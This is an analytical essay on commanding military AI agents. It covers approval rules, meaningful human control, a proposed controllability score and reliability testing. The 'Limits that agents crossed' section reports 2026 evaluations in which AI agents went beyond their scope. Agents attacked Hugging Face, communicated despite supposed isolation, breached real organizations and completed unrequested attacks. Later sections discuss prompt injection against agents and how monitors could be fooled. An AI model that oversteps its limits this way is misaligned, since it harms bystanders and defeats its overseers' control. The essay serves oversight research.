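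Very little of this addresses agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes a Defense Department information centre that knew of no official guidance "specifically on agentic AI". *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules of engagement, operational authorities and oversight requirements all assume a human decision-maker. For example, a rule that lets a unit respond to a hostile act assumes that a person will recognize the act as hostile.

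Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, is less worried. He says in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that existing military rules cover the risk to civilian infrastructure, because operators know about hospitals and schools beforehand and test that the model does what they intend. He also rules out a "human-out-of-the-loop tool". His answer works for a hospital on a known network but is weaker for the haulage company's server, which nobody knew about until the agent found it.

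A governance board at Army Cyber Command currently decides, task by task, whether an agent may work without human intervention, and Eubank says that all work has a human in the loop for now. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), these agents work on defence, attack and network security, and every machine team checks in with people daily. At the speed Eubank described, an agent could do three months of an officer's work between daily check-ins.

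The most detailed public approval rules come from a programme outside the military. In August the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allowed vetted companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups on behalf of federal law enforcement. Officials must approve each operation in writing. The programme's two directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. A company that discovers activity outside the approved limits must immediately stop and report it, and may forfeit a bond of at least $1 million.

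A military order to an agent could use the same elements. The weak point is that the duty to stop begins only when someone discovers the problem. In *License to Hack*, the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that using agents makes it more likely that actions will exceed the approved parameters.

### When an operation counts as an attack

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack apply fully only if the operation is an "attack" in an armed conflict. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Most lawyers agree that a cyber operation qualifies if people can reasonably expect it to injure someone or physically damage something. The Tallinn Manual, a study by an international group of legal experts, takes roughly this view. Under this test, making a fuel pump explode would be an attack, but copying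 the delivery schedule would not.

The disputed cases lie in between, and the invented order is one of them. The ICRC holds that disabling a computer during an armed conflict is an attack even if the machine is physically unharmed. Some governments require physical damage, or at least a loss of function that needs repair. The ECHOTRIBBLE documents define neutralizing a target as deleting it or disabling it, permanently or temporarily, so one agent could perform both acts that count as attacks and acts that do not, and would need some way to tell them apart.

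An agent that decides whether disabling a system counts as an attack is making a legal judgment. The staff can avoid this by treating every disabling step as an attack, which slows operations somewhat but does not require them to define violence in software. Operations that do not qualify as attacks still fall under the duty of constant care for civilians. In peacetime, humanitarian law does not apply, but the UN Charter's ban on the use of force does.

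### Limits that agents crossed in 2026

Even if an order defines the permitted networks perfectly, an agent can go outside them if its own reading of the order is the only thing keeping it inside. Several developers found this in tests in 2026.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

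METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They were still pursuing the assigned task, but somewhere they had no permission to be. A commander who gives an agent a goal and a boundary should expect that the agent may try to cross the boundary to reach the goal.

Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organizations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, notes that a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, although their prompts stated that they had none. The evaluators believed that the network enforced this limit, but it was only written in the prompts.

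The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the Astra tests, so the public version would presumably do this less often. A military unit would probably have to loosen such safeguards too, because they make a model refuse the work the unit wants done.

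None of these tests was a military operation, and none shows how often a military agent would exceed its orders. But even a low rate is serious in long tasks. If an agent took 2,000 steps and each had an independent one in a thousand chance of leaving the permitted area, the chance of at least one violation would be about 86%.

### What a person can decide, and what enforces it

People can run a cyber operation while making very few decisions. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 organizations. People reportedly made only strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving the theft of data, though the Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was that autonomous. Those decisions were enough for spies who did not care about bystanders, but a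 force that has to protect civilians must also decide which effects to allow and when the agent must stop.

The table sets out those decisions for the invented operation.

| Decision | Invented order | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Delay ammunition deliveries to the guns | Nothing automatic. An officer compares the log with the purpose |
| Permitted networks | The artillery unit's supply network only | A filter outside the model blocks every address not on the list |
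| Permitted effects | Read schedules and make the scheduling software unavailable for up to 48 hours | The agent has no tool that deletes data or damages equipment |
| Duration | Six hours | The agent's access expires by the clock |
| Fresh approval | Any unlisted machine, any machine that civilians share, every disabling step | The tool stays locked until a named officer releases it |
| Power to stop | The duty officer or the legal adviser | A switch that the agent cannot alter, which the unit tests beforehand |

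Approving exploration separately from disabling machines keeps the number of approvals small. The officer approves exploration of the listed network once, then judges each machine the agent proposes to disable. At that point the operation again has something like an engagement, with a particular target, a known effect and time to ask who else uses the machine.

Limits written only in the agent's instructions are also vulnerable to enemy manipulation. A language model reads orders and data as one stream of text, so a message planted on an enemy machine may redirect it. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which researchers got past 12 published defences against such manipulation, with success rates above 90% for most of them. A filter outside the model would block a forbidden address even if the enemy had fooled the agent.

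The filter works only if the agent's actions pass through it. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would run on the enemy's devices and report back as little as possible, so a request for approval or an order to stop might never get through. The only limits left would be those built into each copy, such as an expiry time or a lack of certain tools. More contact with the agent would let an officer make later decisions, but it would also make detection more likely. A reasonable rule would be that an agent out of contact may observe devices but not disable them, unless an officer has already approved the particular device and effect.

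Defence justifies giving agents wider authority. In an Army wargame reported by Breaking Defense, simulated attacks arguably adapted too fast for human defenders to keep up. An agent that protects the Army's own network acts on machines the Army controls, and staff can usually unblock a connection that it blocked by mistake. Brian Hermann, who buys cyber tools for the Defense Information Systems Agency, describes a gradual approach in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*. People would first approve each response rule that the software proposes, and later let some take effect automatically. He also worries that an adversary could poison the software and so control the response.

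### Commanding agents and controlling them

Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer writing in War on the Rocks in a personal capacity, argues that the department is wrong to treat its agents as tools. He thinks an agent that acts on a commander's intent while out of contact is closer to a subordinate, and that officers should command it. His argument draws on mission command, as does the proposal for meaningful human command.

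The commander would first learn what an agent can do from its results on particular tasks, since performance is uneven across tasks. Nichols cites a model that solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. The commander would then give the agent an intent within those abilities, with orders that set when to abort, how much risk to accept and when to escalate. Trust would grow as the agent performed well out of contact.

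Nichols proposes year-long trials in which ten people, including a lawyer, run a unit otherwise made up of agents. Each unit would record its mission orders, model versions and human interventions, and count the tasks that no person wrote. His best argument is that agents can pass orders to sub-agents but cannot answer for what they do, so the commander who fielded them should bear full responsibility. He wants to ensure that "no human can hide behind what their agents did".

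He would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop before kinetic force. That limit doesn't suit cyber operations, because shutting down a hospital's computers can kill patients without kinetic force. The White House's limit for private companies is better because it depends on whether anyone is likely to die.

The strongest objection, which also applies to meaningful human command, is that command works on people because of qualities agents lack. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, made this point about ECHOTRIBBLE. He told The Intercept that commanders trust a 19-year-old Marine with live ammunition partly because the Marine knows enough about the world to think "I probably shouldn't do that", and that current public AI does not. Nichols accepts that an agent has no career to end and no guilty mind. He even treats the ability to break a rule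 as what separates a subordinate from a tool, but that ability is undesirable in software that must stay out of a water utility.

Nichols can reply that he does not rely on trust alone. He runs dozens of agents at home to look for underpriced computer hardware, and he limits them with guardrails, kill switches and restrictions on their tools. But these controls would work equally well if he called the agents tools. He also concedes that nobody audits his hobby and that its failures cost only his own money.

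Command is useful mainly because it gives each operation a named officer who must write the limits, know the agent's record and answer for the result. The department could require that now. Before letting agents choose and disable targets while out of contact, it would need evidence that they keep to their limits when nothing else enforces them, and the 2026 tests suggest they don't.

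## Judging whether human control is meaningful

A named officer can answer for an agent's operation without having controlled it, so diplomats and ethicists also want meaningful human control. For years they agreed on that phrase without agreeing on what it meant. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to settle the meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which sets out two conditions, tracking and tracing, in a form that engineers could use as design requirements.

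A human in the loop may control very little. The person may press a button by reflex when a light comes on, or influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter most morally. The person may also have real influence but misunderstand what the system can do.

### From responsibility to control

The account grew out of the philosophical debate on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which depends on the mental process that led to the action.

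That process must respond to reasons, meaning that in a fair range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would have led the person to do so. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour, yet be unable to do it. The process must also be the person's own, which means that the person accepts that it affects the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin have adopted that method, so they cannot blame the coin for the result. Brainwashed people have not adopted the process that drives their actions, so it is not their own.

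Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process that leads to an action beyond the mind. If a commander acts through software, they count the software as part of that process and apply the same two conditions to the commander, the staff and the software together. Control therefore does not depend on how close a person is to the last step. Fischer and Ravizza think that people can be responsible even if their choices have ordinary causes. This matters because, if responsibility required a special power to choose free of all causes, by definition no one could be responsible for a decision handed to a machine.

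### Tracking

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer about to beat Nadal in a final, goes to make coffee, and comes back to see Federer serve for the match. The fan switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain had interrupted the match, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final between the same players. Play later resumed and Federer won. The fan's belief was true and well supported, but it was not knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

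Similarly, a method for finding out whether there are children at a target must report children if they are there and not report them if they aren't. Software can do well on familiar examples and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. They do not require a method to be perfect, and they leave people to set a reasonable threshold for each use.

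The reasons that a system tracks can be those of designers, legislators or policymakers rather than the operator's. They can also be bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that if a commander seeking an advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is to blame for the attack.

This leaves some doubt about what a "reason" is. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones. If a woman takes an umbrella to work, her motivating reason is her belief that it will rain and her wish to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, so if the day stays dry, she had no normative reason to take the umbrella. Veluwenkamp argues that control depends on normative reasons. An addict has very strong motives but lacks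 control because he cannot act on the good reasons he has to stop.

The distinction matters for the seventh truck on the invented brigade's list. The officer wants the crew to strike it because the officer believes it carries shells, but it carries milk, which is a reason not to strike it. Software that acted on the officer's belief would track the officer's motives and miss that reason.

Veluwenkamp's reading creates a problem if, as many moral theories hold, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. Tracking then cannot show whose control it was, since the milk is as much a reason for the engineer as for the officer. He prefers to solve this by using tracking only to test whether the system responds to the right facts and reasons, and tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

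### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracing can hold people responsible for an outcome because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when the crash happens, but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving. A pilot whose aircraft has automatic collision avoidance normally defers to it in a split-second emergency, so the pilot's duty begins before take-off, with checking that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency. The pilot relies on engineers and inspectors for much of this check, and responsibility shifts to them if they did their work badly. Santoni de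 Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to give users a system that users can check.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had little training with it. The weapon is outside meaningful human control because nobody meets both parts of the condition, even though nobody intends harm and the programmers know the facts that could prevent it.

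Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including how accurate it is compared with a human-operated one, whether it can follow the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators have trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this just because a procedure tells them to.

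*Meaningful human control* (2021) recommends a simpler test for each person in such a chain, which is that their ability to control a system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility.

### Immediate and more distant reasons

A person usually has several reasons for the same action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange these reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what a system does. A driver's immediate, or proximal, reason for turning the wheel is to leave the motorway. More distant, or distal, reasons are to get home safely and to be rested for work. Traffic laws and the values behind them, which belong to governments and societies, are more distant still. The scale measures relative distance, so a delay between a decision and the action does not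 by itself make a reason more distant. If a vehicle on Mars steers round a crater 14 minutes after someone on Earth decides that it should, it is still responding to an immediate reason.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the example of the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla driving on "autopilot". The car responded well to its driver's immediate intentions. It would have slowed if he had braked, and it drove itself because he had let it. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car neither detected the lorry crossing its path nor pulled over when he failed to react to repeated warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that a system can obey every command and still leave its user without meaningful control. They also treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system meets to some degree, which suits most real cases better than a pass-or-fail verdict.

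*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents and notes that immediate tracking "can be impeccable while distal tracking fails". Agents are prone to this failure because people give them broad goals in a few words. The invented brigade's agent found and ranked vehicles, as the order literally required. The officer's more distant reasons were to silence the guns and spare civilians, and the list served the second badly.

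### Control spread over a system's life

If control does not require someone to operate the system at the moment it acts, people might exercise it at many points. On the life-cycle view, designers control a system by deciding what it can do, testers by measuring its errors, officials by authorising particular uses, commanders by choosing when and where to use it, and reviewers by correcting it afterwards. Roorda similarly argued in 2016 that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control of an autonomous weapon even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. On this argument, the weapon will act as they intended if they use it in suitable conditions, and their decision is to blame if they use it elsewhere.

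Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a person must make a decision close in time to each attack. Others disagree, partly for a practical reason. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) points out that the fighting may be too fast, or the machines too numerous, for people to steer each one, but that people can still be involved at other stages, including preparation and issuing commands.

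Critics argue that when control is spread this widely, nobody holds it. An engineer can say that the commander chose the area, the commander can say that the testers approved the software, and the tester can say that nobody asked about dairies. All three statements may be true. The same 2023 paper describes a person who "never was in control" because the designers had left too little time and awareness to intervene. A chart of the system's life would show this person as the last safeguard, even though the designers had removed that safeguard years earlier.

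Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work from a distance and that rules and institutions are part of it. But they reject his assumption that existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without ensuring that they do. The critics' objection is therefore convincing against any version of the life-cycle view that only adds up partial contributions. It is much weaker if, at each stage, a named person knows what the people before them decided, what they left open and who will deal with it.

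Language-model agents make human control harder to arrange. Frequent model changes weaken testers' contribution to control. The agent also settles some questions only when it processes the data, and Davidovic argues that people lose the power to interpret at that point. For these questions, a person must be able to decide during the task, which is the purpose of approval gates.

### The invented brigade under both conditions

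The table applies the conditions to the brigade's original procedure, in which one officer approved a finished list of twelve vehicles.

| Condition | Where the brigade meets it | Where it fails | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the facts | Lists covered trucks that stop near the guns at night | Lists the seventh truck whether it carries shells or milk | Repeated runs with one fact changed each time |
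| Tracking immediate reasons | Produces a ranked list, and drops any vehicle the officer removes | The officer cannot restore a discarded truck | A log of each instruction and what changed after it |
| Tracking distant reasons | Looks for trucks that keep the guns firing | Gives no weight to nearby houses | The purpose and limits in writing, dated before the run |
| Tracing, understanding | The engineers may know how the software weighs sources | The officer does not know that informants come last | The test results the officer saw, and the officer's own account of where the software fails |
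| Tracing, responsibility | The officer knows that others will hold the officer answerable for the list | The engineers may assume that officers catch mistakes | A signed statement of who accepted what, and what they knew |

Tracking is the harder condition to check because it concerns what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Even a complete log of the actual run cannot show that, so the staff has to rerun the software with changed data. They could mark the farm as a dairy on the map in one version, remove the informant's report in another, and replace the footage of milk churns with footage of ammunition boxes in a third. If the seventh truck stays on the list with the same label every time, the software is not responding to the cargo.

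Each version needs several runs. If the truck drops off the list in seven runs out of ten when the map shows the dairy, the staff has to decide whether that is good enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold, and the right one surely depends on whether the list leads to a strike or to another look by a drone.

The officer's position also breaks the rule that ability should match authority and responsibility. The officer is responsible for every vehicle on the list and has the authority to remove any of them, but can judge each one only by a label and a single image. A commander could reduce the officer's responsibility, but then nobody would be fully responsible for the strikes. It would be better to increase the officer's ability, as the procedure with three gates does, so that the officer's understanding helps shape the list.

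Tracing would still need its own test. Before the run, the commander could ask the officer what kind of innocent truck the software is most likely to list, because a signed form would not show whether the officer had understood the test results.

### Measuring control during an operation

Tracking and tracing help people who design a system or investigate it afterwards, but they offer little to a duty officer who wants to know whether control is slipping now. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to fill this gap with a framework for military agents. It would replace the question of whether a system is under human control with a running measurement of how good that control is.

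The framework starts from six ways people can lose control of an agent. Sahoo derives each from an ability that older military automation mostly lacked. For example, an agent that follows instructions in plain language can misread an order, which can't happen with a drone that flies between fixed points. The framework scores each failure from 0 to 1, where 1 is full control, and alerts the commander when a score falls below a set level.

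| Failure | What goes wrong | What the measure compares | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something else, perhaps because an enemy has planted false information | The meaning the operator intended and the meaning the agent acted on | 0.7 |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but fits it into its old plan | The change that followed and the change the operator intended | 0.6 |
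| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs what the operator tells it | The agent's confidence and the operator's confidence | 0.6 |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small, permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | The irreversible effects so far and a limit set by the commander | 0.3 |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | The time since the last confirmed update and the longest time allowed | 0.5 |
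| Cascade severance | One compromised agent makes the others defensive, until the whole group stops responding | The agents that respond and behave as ordered, and all the agents | 0.7 |

Three of the formulas carry most of the framework. The correction impact ratio is

correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour

A ratio of 1 means that the correction worked fully, and a ratio near 0 means that it barely changed the agent's behavior. Before deployment, Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as an order to abort, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones. During an operation, the software divides the ratio by a target and caps the result at 1.

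The irreversibility budget assigns each action a score, written ι (the Greek letter iota), from 0 for an action that anyone can undo to 1 for one that nobody can. Reading a database scores 0 and sending an order to release a weapon scores 1. After *t* actions, the agent has used

budget used = ι(action 1) + ι(action 2) + … + ι(action *t*)

When the total reaches the limit the commander has set, the agent must stop and ask a person for permission to continue. The overall score uses the share of the budget still left.

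The control quality score combines all six measures, here called n₁ to n₆:

control quality score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

The score is the lowest of the six measures. Sahoo chose the minimum as a cautious rule, so that good results on five measures cannot hide a bad result on the sixth. If five measures were 1 and one was 0.1, the average would be 0.85, but the minimum would be 0.1.

The score then determines how much freedom the agent keeps:

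- Above 0.8, it continues normally.
- From 0.6 to 0.8, people check it more often and review its measures actively.
- From 0.4 to 0.6, it may take only reversible actions, and its irreversibility budget is frozen.
- From 0.2 to 0.4, it may only protect itself and hold its position, and a person must authorise each action.
- Below 0.2, it goes into a safe state that its designers chose beforehand, such as returning to base or powering down.

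If the value falls below 0.4, software outside the agent removes the agent's access to tools, so nothing the agent writes can prevent the cutoff. Any fall below 0.6 leads to a later review, which must find the cause and decide whether the developer, buyer, commander or someone else was responsible.

### Forty-five minutes at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing.

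| Minute | What happens | Score | Lowest measure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts normally | 0.92 | Correction impact | Normal |
| 23 | The enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones become confident that a valuable target is nearby | 0.64 | Agreement of beliefs | More checks |
| 28 | The commander tells all the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere | 0.58 | Agreement of beliefs | Reversible actions only |
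| 33 | The commander resets the stubborn drone's beliefs about the target and blocks the false source | 0.71 | Irreversibility budget left | More checks |
| 45 | The commander confirms the state of every drone | 0.86 | Not stated | Normal |

The belief reset traces each belief to its sources. The software lowers the drone's confidence in the disputed assessments to a neutral value, and the drone rebuilds them from sources the commander has approved. Its other assessments of the area stay the same. The mission is back to normal twenty-two minutes after the false data arrived, and no one has aborted it.

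The story shows how the parts are meant to fit together, but it is not evidence that they would, because Sahoo chose the numbers and no real or simulated drones flew the mission. Some of the numbers do not fit the formulas. At the start, a correction impact ratio of 0.92 counts as 0.92 in the score, which implies a target of 1. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 counts as 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the edge of the level at which the drones are allowed only to hold their position.

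The recovery at the end has a similar problem. At minute 33 the drones had 71% of the irreversibility budget left, but a final score of 0.86 requires every measure, including that one, to be at least 0.86. Drones cannot take back what they have spent, so the commander must have more than doubled the budget or restarted the count, though neither appears in the story. In a real operation, either change would raise the score without restoring any control.

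Sahoo also writes that the minimum captured the combined effect of the drone's false belief and its resistance to correction, but it did not, because a minimum depends only on the lowest value. The score of 0.58 came from the gap in beliefs and would have been the same if the drone had obeyed the commander perfectly.

### What the score would miss

None of the six measures has been tried in practice, and Sahoo accepts that researchers still have to calibrate them. More data would not solve every problem, because the measure of interpretive divergence relies on a distance that Sahoo does not define. Testers compare the intended and actual meanings of a set of orders, assign each pair a distance from 0 to 1, average the distances and subtract the result from 1. Sahoo says the appendix discusses the distance, but the appendix adds only that it lies between 0 and 1.

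In the brigade, the officer meant only vehicles that bring ammunition, but the agent also included those that bring food and fuel. One tester might call that a distance of 0.1 and another 0.7, so the system's approval could depend on the tester. Averaging can also hide serious errors. A system that interpreted 95 orders perfectly and completely misread five, including an order to abort, would score 0.95, the same as the drones at the start of their mission. The framework also does not explain how a test done before deployment becomes a measurement that changes from minute to minute.

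The measure of belief has a worse flaw, because any disagreement lowers the score, whoever is right. Suppose the brigade's officer is 95% sure that the seventh truck carries shells, and the agent, after receiving new footage of the milk churns, puts the chance at 5%. The gap is 0.9. If the largest gap allowed is 1, the measure falls to 0.1, and the agent goes into its safe state just when it has something important to report. An agent that copied the officer's mistake would get the highest score. In Veluwenkamp's terms, the measure should follow the facts rather than the officer's beliefs.

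Sahoo partly addresses the problem of mistaken operators. The agent must flag a disagreement and show its evidence, which may change the officer's mind. If the officer is not persuaded, the agent must defer, and a reset could replace its correct belief with one based only on sources the officer approves. The paper leaves this problem to the monitoring system, which measures the size of the disagreement, not who is right. A large disagreement should lead a person to review the evidence again before anyone restricts the agent.

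If the agent never receives the new footage, the score looks excellent. The officer and the agent both treat the truck as carrying shells. Corrections work fully, because a vehicle disappears from the list when the officer removes it. The agent only reads stored data, which uses none of its irreversibility budget. The officer has just seen an update, and all six sub-agents respond. Five of the six measures are therefore at or near 1, and the other depends on the undefined distance. The agent would probably be in normal operation even though the truck it recommended striking carried milk.

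That happens because most of the score measures whether the agent follows its operator, which is close to what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mean by immediate reasons. None of it measures whether the officer understands the agent's weaknesses or accepts responsibility for the result. Sahoo does assign duties to developers, buyers, commanders, national regulators and international bodies, which would make it clearer who has to do what. But the programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example also had clear duties.

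The thresholds need work too. Because the remaining budget counts directly towards the score, an agent loses its freedom to take irreversible actions once it has used just over 40% of what the commander allowed. This is well before the budget's own alert at 70%, so the commander's limit would never work as set. Sahoo also warns that enemies could attack the score, for example by feeding in false data so that agents restrict themselves at a critical moment. Varying the thresholds at random would make such attacks harder, but it would also make it harder for a commander to predict when an agent will stop. Someone also has to watch the six measures, state their own confidence in each important assessment and confirm regular updates, which adds work for officers who already have too little time.

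Parts of the framework could still be useful without the overall score. A staff can test the correction impact ratio in exercises where it knows the right answer. For example, it could tell the agent that food does not count as supplies, then check whether the agent removes all the bread vans from the list or only some. The ratio is harder to use in a live operation because nobody can say exactly how much the list should have changed.

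The irreversibility budget suits cyber operations better than target lists because a cyber agent's small steps accumulate. If a unit scores entering a machine at 0.1 and disabling one at 0.6, and sets a budget of 1, the agent could enter four machines and disable one before needing approval. This would flag for review a chain of steps that nobody would have approved as a whole. Someone who knows what each machine does would still have to set the scores. If a server is disabled for two days, an artillery unit that schedules its deliveries on it can recover easily, but a haulage company on the same server can't recover the food that spoiled in the meantime.

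## Choosing between proof of reliability and required human involvement

Tracking, tracing and Sahoo's score all test whether people can steer an agent. A rival approach measures how often the agent is wrong, and would let it act alone once it makes mistakes less often than the people it replaces.

### The case on each side

If tests showed that an agent picks the wrong vehicle once in 100 cases and a human staff three times, a commander who kept the staff would hit two more wrong vehicles in every 100 strikes, and the people in them would die for a principle they never agreed to. The duty to take feasible precautions also seems to favor using the agent, and H. W. Meerveld and colleagues, who call it irresponsible not to use military AI, lean toward this view. Davidovic thinks an agent is probably better than people at one narrow job, choosing where to point sensors, because it can process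 far more data, but she presents this as a likelihood rather than a measured result.

Those who would require human involvement reply that an error rate leaves out other things that matter, such as dignity (Spoljaric's concern) and accountability (Human Rights Watch's). Others doubt that tests can cover what happens in war. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argue that only human reasoning, and no current or emerging algorithm, can assess proportionality. They don't test this claim, and testing it would be hard because a language model can write a fluent proportionality assessment that doesn't show whether it weighed anything.

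Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which governments want a person to decide, however well software performs in tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. As the paper describes them, these commitments make no exception for software that tests well.

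Many positions combine both approaches. In its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic stated that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to power them. Better evidence of reliability would remove this objection. Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability and says the department did not accept. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that without proper oversight such systems could not match the "critical judgment" of professional troops. This claim concerns how well people perform as well as how well the software does.

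ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He still insisted on using Anthropic's model "for all lawful purposes". Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve autonomous weapons, so those purposes could one day include them. The Pentagon and Anthropic seem to have disagreed more about who should set the limit on the model's use than about how reliable the model was.

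### What proof would take

The invented brigade's agent makes thirty choices that affect the list. If it gets each one right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that a list contains no wrong choice is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

About one list in four would contain a mistake. To get 95% of lists right, each choice would need a success rate of

0.95^(1/30) ≈ 0.9983

or 99.83%, which allows one error in about 585 choices.

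Showing that a step is this reliable takes many trials. A step that succeeds 99.83% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,750 trials without a failure, and a worse step has a smaller chance. A tester who sees no failures in 1,750 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the step meets the standard. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 2,775 trials in total for the same confidence.

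Someone also has to know the right answer in each trial. If an analyst takes ten minutes to establish what a truck was carrying, 1,750 trials take about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks, for one of the thirty steps. The staff could reuse the cases on the next model if nobody had trained it on them.

Testing the whole task takes less testing than checking each step separately. Fifty-nine complete runs without a mistake would show, with the same confidence, that at least 95% of lists are right, and testers don't have to assume that the steps fail independently. But each run needs a realistic problem for which the testers already know the correct list, and they can't tell from a failed run alone which step to repair.

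A 95% success rate is also a low standard for a system that lists targets to bomb. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without an error to show that no more than one list in 1,000 is wrong. GZERO Media gives a figure of 5,000 targets a day for Maven with language models. Even if 99.83% of those were right, eight or nine a day would be wrong.

### Why those numbers are too hopeful

Errors are rarely independent. If each of thirty steps is 99% reliable, the share of error-free lists could be as low as 70% if no two errors ever occur in the same run, or as high as 99% if they always occur together. Dependence can therefore raise this share, but it also means that bad runs contain many errors and that safeguards fail together.

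Suppose software misses 10% of outdated records and a reviewer also misses 10%. If they fail independently, 1% of the outdated records get past both. If the reviewer stops looking because the software is supposed to catch them, nearly 10% do. Accounts of the strike on the school at Minab suggest that the reviews there were similarly not independent checks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports officials saying that the order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalizing targets, and that some staff expected Maven to flag dated intelligence. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that people reviewed the building again after 2019, but the main targeting database still did not change.

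The same caution applies to the trials. If the 1,750 images all show one army's trucks on one road in one week, they provide far less evidence than 1,750 independent trials would.

Reliability can also change with conditions. According to Bloomberg figures reported by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. These figures concern image recognition, and the software has probably changed since, but they show that a test in summer may reveal little about performance in winter. The count of failure-free trials must also restart when a new model is introduced, and may have to restart after a change to the old one that looks purely technical.

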